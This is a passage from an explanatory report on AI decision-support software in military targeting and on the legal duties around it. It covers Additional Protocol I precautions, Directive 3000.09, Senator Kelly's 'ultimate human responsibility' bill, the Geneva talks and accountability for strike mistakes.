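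The case for limiting the number of recommendations per hour rests on arithmetic rather than experiments. In the example above, the limit keeps errors at 0.24 an hour but leaves 43 correct recommendations waiting. The delay does little harm if the targets are buildings that will still be there tomorrow. For the patrol by the canal, however, one of the 43 could be the mortar team, so requests from troops under fire would have to go to the front of the queue. Units would then have a reason to call every request urgent, much as Talon Anvil's members reportedly claimed self-defence.

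All these remedies apply only to recommendations that a person sees. Kahn and colleagues note that their experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) warns that automation could narrow a commander's choices without the commander noticing, as the Air Force's ranked lists could. If the system never shows a reviewer a clinic, he can't reject a target because of it, even if he has five minutes for every recommendation.

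## Legal rules on who must decide

Neither the law of war nor Pentagon policy sets a minimum time for checking a machine's recommendation. The law requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, and the policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without clearly defining them. A reviewer with one minute per target could comply with both. Several members of Congress proposed firmer rules in 2026, but none had become law by early December.

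### The duties that attach to an attack

Most of the relevant law is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to distinguish civilians and civilian objects from military targets, and to attack only military targets. Its rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Article 57 adds a list of precautions. Attackers must:

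- take constant care to spare civilians;
- do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful;
- choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise harm to civilians, as far as is feasible;
- hold back if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive;
- cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful or the harm would be excessive.

These duties apply to the people who plan an attack as well as to the commander who approves it. In the orchard example, the analyst who checked the no-strike list helped verify the target, and the observer who called the abort helped protect the people with the handcart.

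The United States has not joined the Protocol, but it accepts distinction, proportionality and precautions as customary law, which binds states because they consistently follow its rules as legal obligations. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual sets out these three rules. In the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025), the international lawyer Davit Khachatryan describes the American standard as the same as the Protocol's. He also stresses that Article 57 requires diligence rather than success. A commander who attacks the wrong building has not broken it if he made every check he reasonably could.

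It is less clear how much doubt should stop an attack. Khachatryan writes that the duty to cancel or suspend arises when new information casts doubt on the target, which is stricter than waiting until the mistake is apparent. At Kunduz, one of the gunship's crew told the others that the correct coordinates pointed to a different compound. This warning did not make it apparent that they were watching a hospital, but it was a good reason to stop and check the target.

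### How time and information limit what is feasible

The same check can be feasible in one attack and not in another. At Kunduz, the crew had time to check the hospital's position with headquarters. According to Khachatryan, a pilot in a supersonic fight may have only seconds to compare his sensors with his mission and decide whether to abort. The law allows for this by judging an attacker on the information reasonably available to him at the time, not on what investigators discover later.

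Better equipment could therefore raise the standard. Khachatryan's example is Fury, an uncrewed aircraft that Anduril is developing to fly ahead of US Air Force pilots. If it draws enemy fire and extends the pilot's view, the pilot will have more time and a clearer picture. A mistake that was once excusable may then count as a failure of diligence. The same reasoning applies to simpler software. If a program can compare a target with the no-strike list in one second, a commander who doesn't use it will struggle to argue that the check was not feasible.

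The argument works best for quick lookups like that one. More sensors don't necessarily produce a better understanding, as the Kabul strike showed. The person approving a strike can't search every data feed in a minute, so information may be in the system without being available to them in any useful sense. If better sensors bring stricter duties, a cynical force might prefer not to buy them. Khachatryan accepts that the benefits depend on design and training, and he wants trials with jamming, decoys and civilians before anyone claims those benefits. He cites no court ruling that has raised the standard in this way.

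Lawyers should also consider who caused the shortage of time. If they considered only the minute the last officer had to decide, a headquarters could reduce its legal duties by overloading its staff. The mortar team in the orchard leaves the battalion commander only minutes to decide. But a headquarters that gives one reviewer 60 recommendations an hour has created the shortage itself, and it could usually assign more reviewers or let some targets wait. The attacker also created the hurry at Minab.

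### Directive 3000.09 and software that only recommends

The Pentagon's main policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it reissued on 25 January 2023. According to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, its central requirement is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The wording is flexible because the right level for a system that shoots down incoming missiles may be wrong for one that hunts vehicles near a village. But the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition, so officials who disagree about a weapon can each claim to be applying it.

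The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This includes weapons that a person is watching and can stop. *S. 4656* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, also includes weapons that an operator supervises.

Software that only recommends may fall outside this definition. Suppose a program marks a vehicle, an analyst accepts the mark, a commander approves an attack, and a controller clears a crew to drop an ordinary guided bomb. Because the bomb did not select the vehicle and the program is not a weapon, the directive's special review for autonomous weapons is not required, even if nobody would have noticed the vehicle without the program. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an academic journal article by a US Army lawyer, describes a regulatory gap for AI used in developing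 targets. The gap is in the rules about AI; the law of war and the rules of engagement still apply to the strike.

In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (July 2026) wrote that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant, but he favoured updating the Pentagon's definitions rather than replacing them.

The Protocol requires states to review new weapons for lawfulness, but software changes after a review, and lawyers disagree on whether decision-support software needs another one when a developer retrains or replaces its model. The Cove recommends specifying which changes should trigger a new review. It cites the US government's dispute with Anthropic as an example of a supplier changing while the rules for its product are still being written. The dispute began in February 2026, when an executive order ended the company's federal contract.

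President Trump ordered changes to the directive on 5 June 2026. According to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026), he told the Pentagon in a memorandum to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. In the memorandum, he also called for "rigorous oversight" but did not specify who would provide it.

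The order shows how easily the executive can revise a directive. The advocacy group ARI urged Congress to act with this weakness in mind. Its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that federal law does not clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from choosing and killing a person without real human control.

### Senator Kelly's "ultimate human responsibility"

Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona and former Navy combat pilot, introduced a bill on the subject on 4 June. Six days later the Senate Armed Services Committee added its central idea to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Breaking Defense (2026) reported a committee vote of 18 to 9. Kelly voted against the defence policy bill because of its cost and the administration's conduct of the war with Iran.

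The committee's text would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". Systems would have to be designed and used so that commanders and operators can "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) adds that the text essentially bans using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment".

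Kelly defined his phrase in his own bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026). A commander or operator must be able "to exercise informed human agency", which means understanding the setting in which the system operates, supervising or stopping its use of force, and ensuring that it complies with the law. "Informed" is the most important word for software that recommends targets, because someone who knows only that a program chose a target could hardly meet this test. The committee drew on large parts of Kelly's bill but based its text mainly on another one, so the definition may not survive.

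The other bill came from two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. According to the Office of Senator Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026), operators would have to be able to monitor an AI system, notice unintended behaviour and switch the system off, and the amount of human oversight would depend on which of two risk levels the system fell into. An off switch is essential for a drone that chooses its own targets. It is much less useful to a commander reading a list of recommendations, who can already ignore the list but may not know which entries are wrong.

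The table applies the duties in Kelly's bill to the orchard strike, supposing that software had advised on it.

| Point in the strike | What the bill would require | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Positive identification | Staff receive enough information about the system's status and "decision logic" to understand it, and keep up their skill in identifying targets without it | Whether a second source must confirm the target |
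| Ground commander's approval | The commander can understand the situation and supervise or stop the system's use of force | How much time he must have |
| Final clearance | Somebody can intervene, and can take manual control if the enemy jams or deceives the system | Whether a person must clear each attack |
| After the strike | The system keeps records of the target data, its logic and what people did; staff report failures and near misses | Who answers for a mistake |

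These duties would fall on the secretary of defense, who would have to buy suitable systems and train people to use them. They would not require the battalion commander to do anything new before approving a strike. Most of the design duties also apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and several only "when appropriate given system design", so the designer of a weapon that cannot be recalled might argue that a way to recall it was not appropriate for that design.

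Unlike Directive 3000.09, the bill covers any "artificial intelligence capability" as well as autonomous weapons. That would probably include a program like Maven, although the bill doesn't define the term. But only autonomous weapons that can attack without human supervision would need a certificate from the Pentagon's testing office before use and retesting after a major software update. The committee also wants the testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the administration proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

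Kelly's bill would set up a central record of incidents, modelled on airlines' reporting systems. This less noticed part of the bill may be the most useful for decision support, and the committee kept the idea. Under Kelly's version, staff would have to report cases in which software selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if a person then stopped the attack. A headquarters could use these reports to learn what kinds of mistakes its software makes, but it would also need to count the correct recommendations to calculate how often those mistakes occur.

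Kelly's bill would allow autonomous weapons that pass certification, and the Arms Control Association describes the committee as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons and urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Small Wars Journal's claim that the amendment would prevent the removal of people from the "kill chain" is therefore too strong.

Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill with a more specific rule. For its first five years, the bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI. This would have helped at Barisha, where it would have required evidence about the vehicle beyond Maven's detection. It might not have helped at Minab, because the outdated record that led to the strike did not come from AI and could have served as the second source. The rule would work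 better if the second source also had to be recent and independent of the first.

The defence bill then stalled. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that senators voted 50 to 46 on 14 July to begin considering it, short of the 60 votes needed. The House passed its own version by 216 to 212 on 22 July, and by November committee staff were negotiating a compromise. The bill's contents still seemed unsettled in early December, when Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that the Pentagon planned to work with Congress that month on proposals for a new autonomous warfare command. A committee had approved Kelly's provision, but the full Senate had not voted on it.

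If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. The idea would still have a good chance of returning, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee.

### The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme

The law requires constant care to spare civilians but doesn't specify which staff should provide it. By the time of the Minab strike, Pete Hegseth had cut most of the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm. Military lawyers, intelligence analysts and the no-strike list remained, but hardly anyone had the specific job of looking for civilians.

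The duty to verify a target stays the same after these cuts, but some checks become harder to carry out in time, and a government could then argue that they were not feasible. That argument would be weak if the government had dismissed the people who used to do those checks, just as it would be if the government had overloaded a reviewer.

Kelly's bill would create a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Office under the secretary of defense. The office would write policy, oversee how staff consider civilians in targeting, coordinate investigations and report to Congress. It would be harder for a future secretary to abolish than an office that exists only under Pentagon policy. But the bill does not set a minimum number of staff or require the office to review any target before an attack, so a secretary could comply with a very small team. The final act could also omit the office even if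 it keeps the words "ultimate human responsibility".

### What the talks in Geneva cover

In November 2026, members of the United Nations' Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of weapon, agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. Some countries had rejected the word "negotiate", according to *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks*, a Banner and Backbone newsletter that summarises press reports. Nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly, while the United States had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding instrument. The instrument due by 2028 may also be non-binding, and every member has to agree to it.

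The talks concern weapons that can select and kill a target without a person making the final decision. That description does not cover a program that recommends a target to a commander, however quickly the commander approves it. Even an agreement in 2028 could leave the use of Maven unchanged.

America's allies also describe the human role differently. Britain's policy calls for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In September 2025, 42 states jointly advocated "meaningful human control". The Cove observes that the underlying law is the same but that the wordings imply different procedures, training and record-keeping. An Australian commander who receives a recommendation from an American program may therefore be relying on checks designed for a different policy.

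### Whether final approval is enough

The Cove illustrates the problem with an imagined Australian commander who receives a strike recommendation from a partner's software with a confidence score of 0.94. Analysts he has never met have watched the target for 16 hours. He has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 seconds for legal advice. He asks his legal adviser whose standard applies, puts one question to the partner's intelligence staff, and approves the strike. The strike goes well, but in The Cove's account he was lucky to have invented the right procedure on the spot.

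Admiral Cooper's assurance that people make the final decision would be true of this commander, and there is a good argument that his approval is enough. Commanders have always relied on work they could not check. The battalion commander in the orchard example did not recalculate the collateral damage estimate or inspect the no-strike list, and nobody would expect him to while shells were landing. If testing has shown that a program makes fewer mistakes than a tired analyst, it is reasonable for a commander to rely on the program at least as much as on the analyst. Soldiers could die during a compulsory five-minute review, and the commander is better placed than a legislator to judge how long he can wait. He also remains a named person whom investigators can question.

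DiNapoli argues on the other side that the phrase "human in the loop" sets no standard for the quality of a person's involvement, and that it encourages policymakers to add somebody at the end and neglect the people whose earlier decisions shaped the recommendation. Whether somebody is "in" the loop also depends on how the task is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but only supervising if the task is keeping a distance from the car in front. The imagined commander is likewise in full control if the task is approving a strike, but has had almost no part in choosing the target. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control, exercised at several stages of a system's development and use.

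This side's most persuasive point is that an approval protects people only if the commander might have refused. A commander who can't tell a good recommendation from a bad one will give both the same answer, and in some experiments people gave up correct judgements because a machine disagreed. Relying on staff is different because the commander can question them. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, told Small Wars Journal that oversight should be "meaningful rather than ceremonial". Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

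Requiring information is easier to justify than requiring a fixed amount of time. The imagined commander needs to know what the 0.94 measures, since it could be the probability that the object is a truck, regardless of whose truck it is. He also needs at least one piece of recent evidence that did not come from the program. In close air support he will often have this already from an observer or an aircrew, so the requirement would seldom delay help to troops under fire. It would slow a headquarters that approves targets from a long list, but such a headquarters usually has less reason to hurry.

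The Cove proposes draft procedures along these lines. An operator would read out the score, the model's name and the source of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each. A second officer would have to agree to strikes above a set level of risk. The legal adviser would first ask whether the target is lawful based on evidence independent of the AI. Units could test these procedures in exercises without waiting for Congress, and measure how much delay they add.

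### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose an analyst fails to update the record for a building that is a clinic. A company's program recommends attacking the building without showing how old the record is, and a commander approves the attack after 90 seconds.

The commander is responsible for his own decision and can't transfer the blame to the program, which has no legal responsibility. An investigator would ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the same information, much as General Garrett did after Baghuz. The program's recommendation is part of that information and may help the commander's defence if he had good grounds to trust it, but it helps much less if he could have seen the date of the record with one click.

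Command responsibility is a separate rule in Articles 86 and 87 of the Protocol and in customary law. It makes a commander answerable for violations by his subordinates if he knew or had reason to know about them and failed to take feasible steps to prevent or punish them. The Cove uses it as the legal basis for handling strikes that many people contributed to. The rule fits staff better than software, because a program is not a subordinate who can break the law. In a Lieber Institute article, Khachatryan nevertheless compares a pilot supervising an autonomous aircraft to a commander with effective control over his troops, and expects investigators to ask whether the pilot understood the aircraft's alerts and set suitable limits. A general who knew that his reviewers were approving targets without reviewing them could be answerable if those approvals led to an unlawful attack.

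The analyst would most likely face retraining or a reprimand, if anything. Honest mistakes rarely amount to war crimes, and when several people each make a small one, perhaps no one has done anything bad enough for a serious penalty. The state is still responsible for what its forces did, but that may mean little to the victims if the state keeps its investigation secret.

The company's position is the least settled. Kelly's bill would impose duties on the Pentagon but not on vendors, so a vendor would answer mainly to its customer under the contract. Palantir has disclaimed responsibility for the data in Maven. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, thinks developers do bear responsibility, and told Small Wars Journal that their decisions matter more as systems become more autonomous. In the clinic example, the company's responsibility would depend largely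 on the contract. If the contract required the program to show the age of each record, the company failed to deliver what it had promised. Otherwise, the officials who wrote the contract share the blame.

The Pentagon could settle much of this before a strike by naming one person who must keep the records current and another who must decide what warnings the program gives. Investigators would then need to know what the commander saw. Khachatryan proposes a record that nobody can alter unnoticed, containing the software version, the sensor data, the warnings and their times, and any moment when a person hesitated or overruled the system. An investigator could use it to tell whether the program warned the commander about the clinic and whether he then had time to refuse.
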